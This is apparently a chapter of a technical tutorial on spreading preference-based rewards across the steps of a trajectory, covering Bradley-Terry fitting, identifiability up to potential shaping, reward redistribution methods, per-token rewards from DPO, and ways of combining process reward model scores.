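Developers usually fit the per-step terms by minimizing the 2017 Bradley-Terry loss on their sums, whichever quantity people add up when they judge a trajectory. That loss depends only on each trajectory's total, so it constrains the reward of any single step only indirectly.

### One gradient step

Suppose a judge prefers σ¹ to σ², and the current reward model gives that choice a probability of p. The loss for this pair is −log p, where p is the logistic function of S(σ¹) − S(σ²). Its derivative with respect to the reward of a single step is

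−(1 − p) for every step of σ¹, and +(1 − p) for every step of σ².

Gradient descent moves each reward in the opposite direction to its derivative, so it raises the reward of every step in the preferred trajectory by the same amount and lowers the reward of every step in the other trajectory by that amount. The amount is larger when the model gave the judge's choice a lower probability. It is 0.95 times the learning rate if that probability was 5%, and 0.05 times the learning rate if it was 95%. A brilliant move and a blunder in the same trajectory get the same change, so a single comparison assigns no credit within a trajectory.

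Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran into this problem when they used comparisons to repair reward functions. Their method starts from a human-written reward function and learns a correction to add at each step. Each comparison pairs a trajectory from a policy trained on the current reward with one from a reference policy, which need not be good. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction can either raise the preferred trajectory's reward or lower the other's, and the label doesn't determine which. With the standard loss, the corrected reward was too high for the reference policy's bad actions. In all four test tasks, policies trained on this reward performed worse and less consistently than policies trained on a reward learned with a modified loss.

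The modified loss penalizes corrections to preferred trajectories and to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly, so the corrections apply mainly to rejected trajectories. This makes sense if the written function gives too much reward to some behaviour, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue it does in most known cases where an agent exploits a badly written reward.

### How several comparisons separate steps

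Suppose there are three kinds of step, x, y and z, each with its own adjustable reward, and write xy for a trajectory with step x followed by step y. When two trajectories are compared, a step that occurs in both has its reward pushed up once and down once, and these pushes cancel. Only the difference in how often each kind of step occurs affects the fit. Bewley and Lecue write their model in this form, with the difference in score equal to r · (n¹ − n²), where r lists the rewards and n¹ and n² count the steps of each kind in the two trajectories.

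| Comparison | Log-odds of choosing the first |
|---|---|
| xy against zz | x + y − 2z |
| xz against yz | x − y |
| xy against yx | 0 |
| xyz against xy | z |

Suppose all three rewards start at 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and the judge prefers xy to zz. The predicted probability of this choice was 50%, so the rewards of x and y each rise to 0.05, while the reward of z falls to −0.10 because z occurs twice. At this point, x and y still have equal rewards. If the judge then prefers xz to yz, the reward of x rises to 0.10, the reward of y falls back to 0, and the reward of z doesn't change because z occurs once in each trajectory.

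With unlimited labels, we can calculate the log-odds from the share of judges who make each choice. Suppose 88% choose xy over zz and 88% choose xz over yz. Both log-odds are then 2, so x + y − 2z = 2 and x − y = 2. Solving these, x is worth 2 more than z, and y is worth the same as z. The comparison of xy with zz alone would fit equally well if y, rather than x, were worth 2 more than z, or if x and y were each worth 1 more than z.

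If two steps occur equally often in every trajectory, comparisons determine only the sum of their rewards. This happens, for example, when an agent opens a file once before each edit and at no other time.

Long trajectories seldom repeat a step exactly, so a table with one reward per step would rarely apply to new trajectories. A neural network instead computes the reward from features of the step, so an update that raises the reward of one step also raises it for similar steps. Over many comparisons, features more common in preferred trajectories gain reward, while updates to features equally common in preferred and rejected trajectories roughly cancel. The division of credit therefore depends on which steps the network treats as similar.

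Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, argue that the division of reward among steps can be arbitrary when labels are scarce. Many reward functions give the preferred trajectories higher totals, and the one that training finds may distribute reward wrongly within each trajectory even if its totals are right. It then fails on new trajectories, unless the developer adds a prior assumption about which steps matter.

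### Constants and length

A constant added to the reward of every step cancels only when the trajectories being compared have the same length. Otherwise, a constant of 0.1 adds 9 more points to a 100-step trajectory than to a 10-step one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 9-point difference in total reward corresponds to odds of about 8,000 to 1.

*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small diagnostic tasks, tests what happens when learned rewards have the wrong sign and the agent can end an episode early. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. In one version every step earns +1, so the agent should keep alternating, and in the other every step earns −1, so it should end the episode. An algorithm that wrongly learns a negative reward for everything does well in the −1 version and badly in the +1 version.

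*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both biases in agents that learn by imitating demonstrations. Agents whose rewards were always positive never learned the tasks, and their episodes always lasted until the time limit. Agents whose rewards were always negative did well when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When there were other ways to end it, they had shorter episodes but succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could be positive or negative.

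Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes, though for a different reason. If an episode ends when the robot falls over, the ending gives the agent information about the task, and they wanted such information to come only from human feedback. In the robotics tasks, they replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn.

Comparisons of trajectories with different lengths determine the constant if the judge adds up steps. Suppose instead that the judge goes by average quality. This judge is indifferent between one good step and two, and between one bad step and two, so an additive model must give both kinds of step a reward of 0. But then the model can't represent the judge's preference for good steps over bad ones. A sum fitted to such labels is a compromise, and whether it favours long trajectories depends on which comparisons the developer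 collected.

### Potential shaping

Potential shaping changes the rewards in a less obvious way. Take any function Φ of the state, called the potential, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state. Along a trajectory of n steps, the intermediate potentials cancel, leaving

new return = old return + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Without discounting, shaping changes the return by Φ(end) − Φ(start). If two trajectories have the same potential at the start and the same potential at the end, both returns change equally and the predicted choice stays the same. This is always so when they start in the same state and finish in the same state. (With discounting and different lengths, the potential at the end must also be 0.)

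In the three-step task, suppose the state is just the number of steps completed. Let Φ be k at the start, a after one step, b after two and 0 at the end. Shaping then adds a − k to the first reward, b − a to the second and −b to the third, whether the step was good or bad. There are six rewards, one for a good step and one for a bad step in each position. Because k, a and b can be chosen freely, comparisons can determine only the three differences between the good-step and bad-step rewards, one for each position.

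Shaping can do more when the state also records mistakes. The table shows the per-step rewards under three reward functions that all represent the all-success rule.

| Trajectory | End reward | Mistake charge | Delayed repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | −10, 10, 1 |
| 101 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −1, 0 | −10, 10, 0 |
| 011 | 0, 0, 0 | −1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The end reward gives 1 after three good steps (111). The mistake penalty subtracts 1 at the first bad step. The delayed offset subtracts 10 for a good first step, adds 10 back at the next step whatever the agent does, and includes the end reward. Under all three, 111 scores exactly one point more than any failure, and all the failures tie, so comparing complete trajectories cannot distinguish these reward functions.

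### What unlimited comparisons determine

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out exactly what a learner could recover about the reward from unlimited data of various kinds. They assume a finite environment, a known discount and a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model with a known amount of noise.

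If the judge compares complete trajectories, the labels determine the reward function except for potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state and the rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach. Suppose two reward functions predict the same choices. Their returns then differ by the same constant for every complete trajectory. Take a reachable state and a fixed path to it. Since the constant is the same however the trajectory continues, the two functions' returns must differ by the same amount for every continuation from that state. This amount depends only on the state, and it is the potential.

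| Data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start; unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every start; unreachable transitions |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of any length | Impossible transitions only |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least the same as for noisy ones, plus the scale of the rewards |

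The result for segments is strong because Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons with an empty segment. An empty segment has a return of 0, so the log-odds of preferring a single step to it equal that step's reward. In practice, judges don't see empty segments. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when segments have a minimum and maximum length.

Knox and colleagues assume segments of equal length and reach a less favourable conclusion. They prove that preferences based on partial return may fail to identify a reward function with the right optimal policies when the judge makes no errors, when trajectories from the same state can have different lengths, or when each segment is a single step, since a choice between single steps doesn't show how much to discount later rewards. The two papers don't contradict each other, because comparisons between segments of different lengths fix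 the constant that comparisons between segments of equal length leave open.

A judge who makes errors reveals more than one who doesn't, because the error rate depends on the gap between the two trajectories' total rewards. A Bradley-Terry judge picks the higher total 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and almost always when it is 10, while an error-free judge picks it every time in both cases. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring the gap this way relies heavily on the errors having exactly the assumed form. They find that noisy comparisons determine the rewards well enough to find an optimal policy in the same environment. Noiseless comparisons can be insufficient when outcomes are uncertain, since choosing between gambles requires knowing the sizes of the gaps.

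*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that potential shaping and positive scaling of the reward correspond exactly to adding a constant to the return and multiplying it by a positive number. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms determine a utility function only up to these same two changes.

Learning from demonstrations is similarly limited, because observed behaviour determines rewards only up to a state potential. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to economists' work on repeated choices, where Magnac and Thesmar proved it in 2002. According to the note, determining rewards more precisely requires restricting their form or adopting a convention that fixes the potential. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

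Marklund and Van Roy prove that if judges instead compare partial trajectories by bootstrapped return, their comparisons determine the reward up to a positive scale and an added constant.

### Same returns, different training

Potential shaping doesn't change which policies are optimal, provided the agent uses the same discount as the shaping formula. Under all three reward functions in the table, the best policy is to do every step well, but some of them are easier to learn from than others. With the end reward, the agent gets no signal until it completes three good steps in one attempt. With the mistake charge, the agent gets a penalty immediately after the first mistake in each attempt, which is what made Q-learning faster in the experiments on regret. With the delayed repayment, a good first step looks very bad at first, so an algorithm that relies on a critic's predictions will discourage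 it until the critic learns to predict the repayment.

The optimal policy can also change if the developer fits the rewards without discounting and then trains an agent that discounts. With γ = 0.9, the delayed repayment makes 111 worth −10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 1 = −0.19, while a bad first step leads to a return of 0, so the best policy is to fail the first step on purpose. With the end reward, 111 is worth 0.81 and is still the best trajectory. Both reward functions fit the undiscounted comparisons perfectly.

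Rewards with identical returns can generalize differently when the environment changes. Shaping stays harmless if the reward model takes the next state as an input, because the shaping terms still cancel along any new path. A model that takes only the state and action has to use the average potential of the next states in the old environment, which may be wrong in the new one. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a reward learned from demonstrations can depend on the next state, its expected value in the new environment could be any number wherever an action's effects differ. Comparisons of complete trajectories avoid this ambiguity, but they don't constrain the reward for transitions that were unreachable during training.

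With limited data, the reward is also poorly constrained in states the agent could reach but rarely visited. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney and colleagues (2023) tested this by freezing a learned reward and training a new agent on it from scratch. On a simulated running robot, they varied the original agent's total training during label collection from 1 million to 8 million time steps, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. The original agent improved with more training, but new agents trained on the resulting reward did worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that a skilled agent supplies mostly clips of good behaviour, so the reward model learns too little about the bad behaviour that every new agent starts with.

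McKinney and colleagues saw the mechanism more clearly in a two-room environment where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents rarely went outside, so the labels contained little information about the outside room, and the networks sometimes gave it spuriously high rewards. Some new agents trained on a single network's rewards did better than the original, but almost as many got close to zero reward. When they averaged five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The labels in both experiments came from simulated judges who followed the summed Bradley-Terry model exactly, so a wrong model of the judge can't explain the failures.

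### Fitting a sum to the all-success rule

Suppose the developer fits a sum of per-step rewards to a judge who does not add up steps. In the three-step task, the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model with all-success scores, so the judge prefers 111 to any failure 73% of the time and is equally likely to prefer either of two failures. The developer collects unlimited labels, divided equally among all 28 pairs of trajectories, and fits a sum in which a good step in position t gets wₜ more reward than a bad one.

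The rule treats the three positions alike, so the best-fitting weights are equal. Call their common value w. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

15σ(w) + 12σ(2w) + 3σ(3w) = 12σ(1) + 9,

where σ here means the logistic function. The solution is w = 0.235.

| Pair | Judge chooses the first | Fitted sum predicts |
|---|---|---|
| 111 against 110 | 73% | 56% |
| 111 against 000 | 73% | 67% |
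| 110 against 100 | 50% | 56% |
| 110 against 000 | 50% | 62% |

The error is clearest in the pair 110 and 100. The judge has no preference between them, but the fitted sum scores 110 above 100 by the same margin as 111 above 110, because each pair differs by one good step. A more decisive judge doesn't help. If the judge picks 111 over any failure 99.3% of the time, the best weight rises to 0.54, and the sum predicts a 63% chance that the judge picks 111 over 110 and the same chance that it picks 110 over 100.

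The best-fitting weights also depend on which trajectories the developer compares. Suppose the trajectories come from a policy that does each step well with probability 0.9. Most informative pairs then compare 111 with a trajectory that has one mistake, and the best weight is 0.83. The sum now predicts 70% for 111 over 110, close to the true 73%, so the fit looks good. But it also predicts 70% for 110 over 100, which is worse than before. Comparisons between two failures are rare in this data, so this error adds little to the average loss. If the judge were adding up steps, unlimited labels would give the same weights for both sets of comparisons.

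A developer can test for this problem by checking whether improving a step has the same effect whatever the other steps are, as a sum requires. Improving the second step turns 101 into 111 and 000 into 010, but this judge prefers the improved trajectory 73% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

### Short segments or whole trajectories

Shorter segments make credit assignment easier. If one mistake makes a 100-step trajectory worse than another, a label comparing the two only narrows the mistake down to 100 steps, while a label comparing five-step clips narrows it down to five. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues nevertheless used complete trajectories, which ranged from 100 steps in a small grid world to 5,760 in a simulation of insulin treatment. They acknowledge this makes credit assignment harder and suspect it caused some of the noise in their results.

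Their reason was that partial return and regret predict the same choice between complete trajectories with the same start and end states, if each action's result is deterministic. The two scores then differ only by potential shaping with V\* as the potential, which cancels when the trajectories are compared. Labels on complete trajectories are therefore safer if the developer doesn't know which model is right, but the developer can't use them to find out.

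Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' argument is about how to simulate a judge realistically. Their tasks were too complex for them to compute regret, and simulated judges who compared segments by partial return would have answered differently from real people. They did not test whether a real person can reliably compare two 5,760-step records of insulin doses.

Short segments can also hide that the judge's rule isn't a sum. Suppose the all-success judge of the three-step task sees clips of one step each. The judge prefers a good step to a bad one 73% of the time, and a sum with a weight of 1 for each step fits these labels perfectly. But the fitted sum predicts that the judge will choose 110 over 100 73% of the time, when the true figure is 50%. Two-step clips would reveal the error, since the judge prefers 11 to 10 but is indifferent between 10 and 00. To detect an interaction between steps,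 a clip has to contain all of them.

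## Choosing how to spread a trajectory score over its steps

Many sets of per-step rewards have the same total, since potential shaping can move reward from one step to another without changing the sum. Reward redistribution methods use a rule to select one of these sets, such as giving every step an equal share. The choice affects how fast an agent learns, and a poor rule can reward mistakes.

### Spreading a known return

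The earliest of these methods are for ordinary reinforcement learning, in tasks where the agent receives the return only at the end of an episode. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes several of them.

RUDDER, from 2019, trains a recurrent neural network to predict the final return from the steps so far. A step's reward is the change it makes to this prediction. In the three-step task with a plain sum, if the policy does each step well with probability 0.8, a perfect predictor starts at 2.4. For the trajectory 100, the prediction rises to 2.6 after the good first step, then falls to 1.8 and finally to 1. The rewards are +0.2, −0.8 and −0.8, which equal the advantages of the three actions. They add up to −1.4, the final score minus the initial prediction. That prediction is the same for every trajectory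 with the same start, so subtracting it doesn't affect their ranking.

RUDDER assigns credit to the steps where the network's predicted return changes. If an agent picks up the wrong key and the prediction falls only when the door won't open, the negative reward goes to trying the door.

Uniform spreading, which Lin and colleagues call IRCR, gives every step an equal share of the episode's return, so it needs no predictor. Because the shares within a trajectory are equal, finding out which steps mattered requires averaging over many trajectories. In the three-step task, trajectories with a good first step have an average return of 2.6, and those with a bad one average 1.6, so a good first step gets an average share of 0.87 and a bad one gets 0.53. However, a useless step also gets a high share if it usually occurs alongside good ones.

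A developer can instead train a reward function so that its predicted rewards over each trajectory sum as closely as possible to the return. Each update on a 1,000-step episode then requires 1,000 reward predictions. Randomized return decomposition samples only a few steps, scales up the sum of their predicted rewards, and fits the result to the whole return.

Sampling also changes which rewards fit best. Averaged over samples, the loss is the squared error of the full sum plus a penalty for uneven rewards, which make the scaled-up sum depend on which steps are sampled. For the trajectory 100, the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. If the method samples one step and multiplies its reward by 3, it predicts 3, 0 or 0 for a return of 1, an average squared error of 2. Equal rewards of ⅓ give no error. The method therefore fits every reward to the uniform share when it samples one step, and becomes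 ordinary regression when it uses all the steps.

### Scoring parts of a trajectory

Lin and colleagues' own method, Diaster, cuts a trajectory in two at a random point. It trains a recurrent network f to score both parts so that

f(first part) + f(second part) ≈ return of the whole trajectory.

The network scores the trajectory up to and including a step, then scores it without that step, and the difference is the step's provisional reward. Neither score has to be computed as a sum over steps. This difference can depend on the whole history, so a second network learns its average for each state and action, and the agent trains on that average. On all four tasks that Lin and colleagues tested, the agent did worse when it trained on the raw differences instead.

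They prove that if the scores fit, the new rewards have the right expected total. Each action's expected future reward then differs from its true value by an amount that depends only on the state, so the best action stays the same.

Diaster relaxes the additive form less than it appears to. Lin and colleagues still assume that hidden per-step rewards add up to the return. The return must also be a sum over steps if the scores fit exactly at every cut and any first part can precede any second part. In the three-step task, the cut after the first step shows that this step doesn't interact with the other two, and the cut after the second step shows the same for the third. The score of every first part must then be a sum over steps too. The extra freedom may help the network during training, but Diaster can't represent the all-success rule unless the state records earlier mistakes.

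Diaster beat RUDDER on all seven simulated robot tasks tested, which had episodes of up to 1,000 steps. On most of them, it also needed less experience to learn than uniform spreading and randomized return decomposition, but it was slightly worse than both at making a humanoid stand up. Lin and colleagues also tested different numbers of cuts on four tasks. One or five cuts worked best, while making no cuts or cutting at every step worked poorly.

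On four tasks, they also plotted the learned rewards and the hidden true rewards against how far the robot moved forward at each step. The learned rewards rose almost steadily with forward movement, as they should in tasks where the aim is to run. The plots are a visual check and don't include a measured error.

### Credit by attention

With preference data, there is no known return to divide, only a reward model's prediction of it. Verma and Metcalf divide this prediction according to how important each step seems once the trajectory is over. Their method, Hindsight PRIOR, trains a transformer (the type of network behind language models) to predict the next state from the steps so far. The transformer's attention weights determine how much it uses each earlier step. If αₜ is the average weight on step t and G is the predicted return of the clip, the target reward for that step is

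αₜ × G.

Each step's target is its weight times G, so if G is 10, a step with a weight of 0.3 has a target of 3. The reward model learns from the usual preference loss plus a penalty for missing these targets.

Verma and Metcalf argue that people attend to the moments that best summarize a behaviour, and that these moments also best predict what follows. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, attention is high when the character lines up to jump from a platform.

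However, a step can be important because it was a mistake. Attention weights are never negative, so every target in a clip has the same sign as the predicted return. If that return is positive, a mistake with a large attention weight gets a large positive target, which the preference loss has to correct.

Hindsight PRIOR did better than four earlier methods in tests with simulated judges. On a scale where an agent trained on the true reward scores 1, it averaged 0.66 on robot-arm tasks, compared with 0.53 to 0.56 for the others. On locomotion tasks, it averaged 0.59, compared with 0.48 to 0.55. On a window-opening task, it did better with 20% of the labels wrong than PEBBLE, the method it extends, did with all of them correct.

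Verma and Metcalf ran two control experiments that help explain these results. Replacing the attention weights with equal shares gave roughly the same performance as PEBBLE, so the gain came from how the method divided the return. When the attention penalty was so large that the preferences had almost no influence, the agent learned nothing. They also report improved "reward recovery", but this measures how much true reward the trained agent collects, not whether the learned reward is right at each step.

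### One score under three rules

Suppose the agent in the three-step task produces 100 and gets a score of 1. The expected score was 2.4, which leaves a shortfall of 1.4 to divide among the steps. The table compares three rules, with made-up attention weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The last column multiplies each step's credit by the gradient for that step's action, which is 0.2 for a good step and −0.8 for a bad one. A positive number means the update makes a good step more likely at that position.

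| Rule | Credit for the three steps | Resulting updates |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | −0.47, −0.47, −0.47 | −0.09, +0.37, +0.37 |
| Attention weights | −0.28, −0.84, −0.28 | −0.06, +0.67, +0.22 |
| Changes in predicted return | +0.20, −0.80, −0.80 | +0.04, +0.64, +0.64 |

All three rules make the bad second and third steps less likely, but only the rule based on changes in predicted return makes the good first step more likely. The other two make it less likely because they can only divide the trajectory's negative score among its steps.

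Averaged over many trajectories, equal shares still push the first step in the right direction, at a third of the strength. But subtracting the expected score is essential, because dividing the raw score of 1 by equal shares or attention weights would give every step positive credit, reinforcing both mistakes.

These updates use each credit only for its own step, whereas most training algorithms use the reward-to-go.

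### Weights inside the preference model

Another approach is to change how the preference model adds up the steps. Preference Transformer, from 2023, scores a clip by a weighted sum,

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

and a transformer learns both the weights and the rewards. The rewards can depend on history, so the model can represent the all-success rule by rewarding a good third step only if the first two were good. But doubling a weight and halving the corresponding reward leaves the score unchanged. The labels therefore can't determine which steps the judge considered important, even if the model predicts every preference correctly.

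Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take the weights from a demonstration instead. For each step of a clip, their method finds the most similar combination of state and action in the demonstration and measures the distance d to it. The step's weight is then

wₜ = exp(−dₜ/c) / Σ exp(−dᵢ/c),

where the sum runs over all the steps in the clip and c controls how unequal the weights are. The weights add up to 1. A preference therefore changes the reward of each step in proportion to its weight, instead of equally.

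This rule can penalize the wrong steps. Suppose two steps match the demonstration exactly, a third is at distance 2 from it, and c is 0.7, the value that worked best in Gao and colleagues' tests. The first two steps get 49% of the weight each and the third gets 3%. If the judge rejected the clip because of the third step, most of the penalty goes to the two that matched.

Gao and colleagues compared methods on eight robot-arm tasks. The table averages their success rates over the tasks.

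| Method | Uses a demonstration | 100 labels | 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | No | 45% | 42% |
| Preference Transformer | No | 34% | 39% |
| Extra comparisons made from the demonstration | Yes | 47% | 45% |
| Weights from the demonstration | Yes | 62% | 69% |

The third row shows that having a demonstration doesn't by itself explain the improvement. LiRE, which learns from ranked lists of trajectories, averaged 56% with 200 labels and did better than demonstration weighting on two tasks. With 200 labels from real people, demonstration weighting succeeded 56% of the time at closing a box and 70% at sweeping an object into a target, compared with 19% and 39% for Preference Transformer.

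How a method uses the weights also matters. Gao and colleagues put their weights into Hindsight PRIOR's rule, which divides the predicted return among the steps and penalizes deviations from the resulting targets. With 200 labels, success on a sweeping task fell from 75% to 37%. They suspect that the extra penalty conflicts with the preference loss.

Gao and colleagues also made the most direct comparison with true per-step rewards of any study discussed here. On a peg-unplugging task, more than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a normalized scale, while most of the plain-sum model's rewards were around 0.4 to 0.5. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another, between the true and learned rewards was 4.46 for the plain sum and 0.48 with demonstration weighting. This compares only how often each reward value occurs, so a model could match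 the distribution perfectly and still reward the wrong steps. Gao and colleagues therefore also show clips from two other tasks, in which their rewards closely follow the true ones over time.

### Per-token rewards from direct preference optimization

A language model trained by direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, but it implies a reward for every token. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives this reward by treating each token as an action.

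Suppose the aim is to maximize the sum of token rewards minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually a copy of the model from before preference training. The strength of the penalty is β. As in Contrastive Preference Learning, the scaled log-probabilities of the optimal policy are its advantages:

β log π\*(a | s) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s),

where s is the text so far and a is the next token. Q\* consists of the token's own reward, a term for the reference model and the value of the text with the token added, s′:

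Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a | s) + V\*(s′).

Substituting this into the first equation gives

β log [π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s).

The left side is the log-ratio, which is positive if preference training has made the token more likely and negative if less likely. The right side is the token's reward after potential shaping, with V\* as the potential. The log-ratios of a response therefore add up to its total reward minus the value of the prompt, which is the same for every response to that prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until the differences between the summed log-ratios match people's choices.

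Suppose a response has three tokens, its score follows the all-success rule, and β is 1. The reference model gets each token right with probability 0.8. The optimal policy then has the following log-ratios.

| Response | Log-ratios | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 0.11, 0.12, 0.14 | 0.37 |
| 101 | 0.11, −0.74, 0 | −0.63 |
| 011 | −0.63, 0, 0 | −0.63 |

The successful response scores exactly 1 more than either failure, as it should. The log-ratios also show where the first mistake occurs in each failure, although the only reward came at the end. Rafailov and colleagues report that trained DPO models can do some credit assignment of this kind, and that searching for responses with high probability under such a model meaningfully improves its output.

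### From log-ratios to step scores

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) use log-ratios to score the steps of mathematical solutions. They train a language model so that the summed log-ratio of a complete solution predicts whether its answer is correct. The sum up to the end of a step scores the unfinished solution, and the reward for the step is the change in this sum over that step.

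They justify this with an identity. If S is the summed log-ratio of a complete solution, the sum up to any point equals

β log E[exp(S/β)],

where the expectation is over the ways the reference model might continue. This follows because the new model's probabilities over all continuations add up to 1. The partial sum is therefore a kind of average of the final scores that could follow.

But the identity holds for any two language models, however badly trained. It guarantees that the partial scores are consistent with the model's final scores. Whether the partial scores predict correct answers depends on how well the final scores predict them.

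The average is also optimistic, because it lies between the ordinary mean and the maximum of the possible final scores. A smaller β brings it closer to the maximum. Suppose correct solutions score 1 and incorrect ones score 0. With β at 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used, a mistake that cuts the chance of success from 80% to 1% lowers the partial score only from 0.99 to 0.77. Yuan and colleagues see some optimism as an advantage, because a weak reference model may rarely finish a solution correctly even when the steps so far are sound.

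The training data were about 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. The main test scored several new solutions to a problem by their lowest step reward and chose the one with the highest score. The method outperformed the paper's own version of Math-Shepherd, which labels steps by sampling continuations and needs about 39 times as much computation as training a model on final answers alone. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the training data brought no improvement. These results show that the step scores help to select correct answers, but they are weaker evidence that each step is scored correctly than a comparison with experts' judgements would be.

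*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists several other methods that infer step scores without step labels. FreePRM, for example, creates provisional labels based on whether the final answer was correct.

### What a token's log-ratio leaves open

Given β and the reference model, unlimited comparisons among all possible responses to a prompt determine the optimal probability of each complete response. These probabilities determine the probability of each token, and therefore every log-ratio. But two judges who assign different token rewards and the same total to every response produce the same log-ratios. A log-ratio therefore measures how a token changes the prospects of the response, not how the judge scored that token by itself.

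An essential token can also have a log-ratio close to zero. If the reference model already gives a token a probability of 99%, training can raise it to 100% at most, so its log-ratio, scaled by β, can't exceed about 0.01β. A value this small is reasonable if credit means improvement over the reference model, but it doesn't mean the token was unimportant.

With limited data, the log-ratios may not be close to these ideal values. As with a summed reward model, a single comparison doesn't distinguish a decisive token from its neighbours, because DPO weights every token's log-probability in a response equally.

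A developer who knows which steps matter can change these weights. *A Dense Reward View on Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion with Preference* (Yang, Chen and Zhou, 2024) does this for models that generate an image by gradually removing noise. The early steps set the outline of the image and the later ones fill in details, so the method multiplies the log-ratio of each successive step by another factor of γ, which is less than 1. With γ at 0.9, for example, the twenty-first step would count about 12% as much as the first. The paper reports results competitive with strong existing methods. The rule assumes that early steps matter more in generating an image, and it wouldn't suit a text whose last sentence contains the decisive error.

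### Sentences before tokens

Several methods divide a reward model's score for a response among its tokens, but *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that assigning credit this finely can make training less stable. People usually judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal is appropriate, and a single token may mean little outside its sentence. Dividing a noisy score among hundreds of tokens can then amplify the noise.

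The method first divides the score among sentences. It replaces each sentence with several variants and records how the reward model's score changes. It uses the results to estimate an influence vector for each sentence, which represents the changes in meaning that most affect the score. A bargaining formula from game theory converts the vectors into shares of the score. If the vectors are at right angles to one another, each sentence's share is proportional to its influence, measured by the length of its vector.

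A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, using positive weights that add up to 1. This network is trained alongside the policy, while the reward model stays fixed. In practice, the weights adjust the size of each token's update, within limits.

All the shares are positive, so if a response has a positive score, a sentence that lowered the score still gets a positive share, as with attention weights. When the influence vectors are at right angles, the share depends only on the size of the change in score with the sentence, not its direction.

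Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to compare the trained model's responses with those of models trained in other ways.

| Alternative | S2T-RLHF wins | S2T-RLHF loses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 53% | 37% |
| Division by the reward model's attention | 52% | 38% |
| Division by Shapley values (each token's average marginal contribution) | 48% | 43% |
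| Sentence shares only | 55% | 35% |
| Token weights only | 49% | 42% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. S2T-RLHF beat the version with only token weights by less than it beat the version with only sentence shares, so these results don't suggest that the sentence level accounts for most of the improvement in quality. The evidence for the sentence level comes mainly from training stability. With aggressive training settings, the token-only version was more likely to become unstable early on, while the sentence-only version remained comparatively stable. Neither result shows whether the method credited the right tokens, and ordinary preference data contain no true token rewards to check against.

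### Marking tokens directly

Much of this work may go toward recovering information that the judge already had. Someone who reads "Toronto is the capital of Canada" in a long response can point to the mistake, but if they are only asked which of two responses is better, their answer doesn't show where the mistake is. A reward model then has to infer what was wrong from many such answers, and the training algorithm has to turn the reward model's score into changes to individual tokens.

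An alternative is to let people highlight good and bad tokens, then train the model to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely in the contexts where they appeared. This could avoid both the reward model and reinforcement learning. It could also collect more information per judgement, since a choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, while pointing to one of 500 tokens can convey about nine bits.

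Even with highlighted tokens, we still have to choose a training loss, and we may need a model to apply the judgements to new text. It can also be unclear which token to mark. The mistake about Toronto could be in the first word, if the writer meant to name the capital, or in the word "capital", if the writer meant to describe Toronto. Other preferences have no definite location. For example, a summary can omit the main point without containing a wrong token.

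## Adding, multiplying or taking the minimum of step scores

A process reward model scores every step of a response, usually with an estimate of the probability that the step is correct. To choose between finished answers, developers sample several responses to a problem, combine each response's step scores into one number, usually their product or minimum, and keep the response with the highest number. They also use the step scores as rewards in training, but there standard reinforcement learning adds them up.

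| Response | Sum | Product | Minimum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten empty steps at 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three sound steps at 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.73 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Ten sound steps at 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Nine sound steps at 0.9, one mistake at 0.1 | 8.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.82 |

Adding the step scores ranks ten steps that go nowhere above a sound three-step solution, 5.0 to 2.7, while taking the minimum ranks them below it, 0.5 to 0.9. The product favors short responses because every score below 1 lowers it. The minimum and the average both score the two sound solutions alike, but the mistake barely lowers the average.

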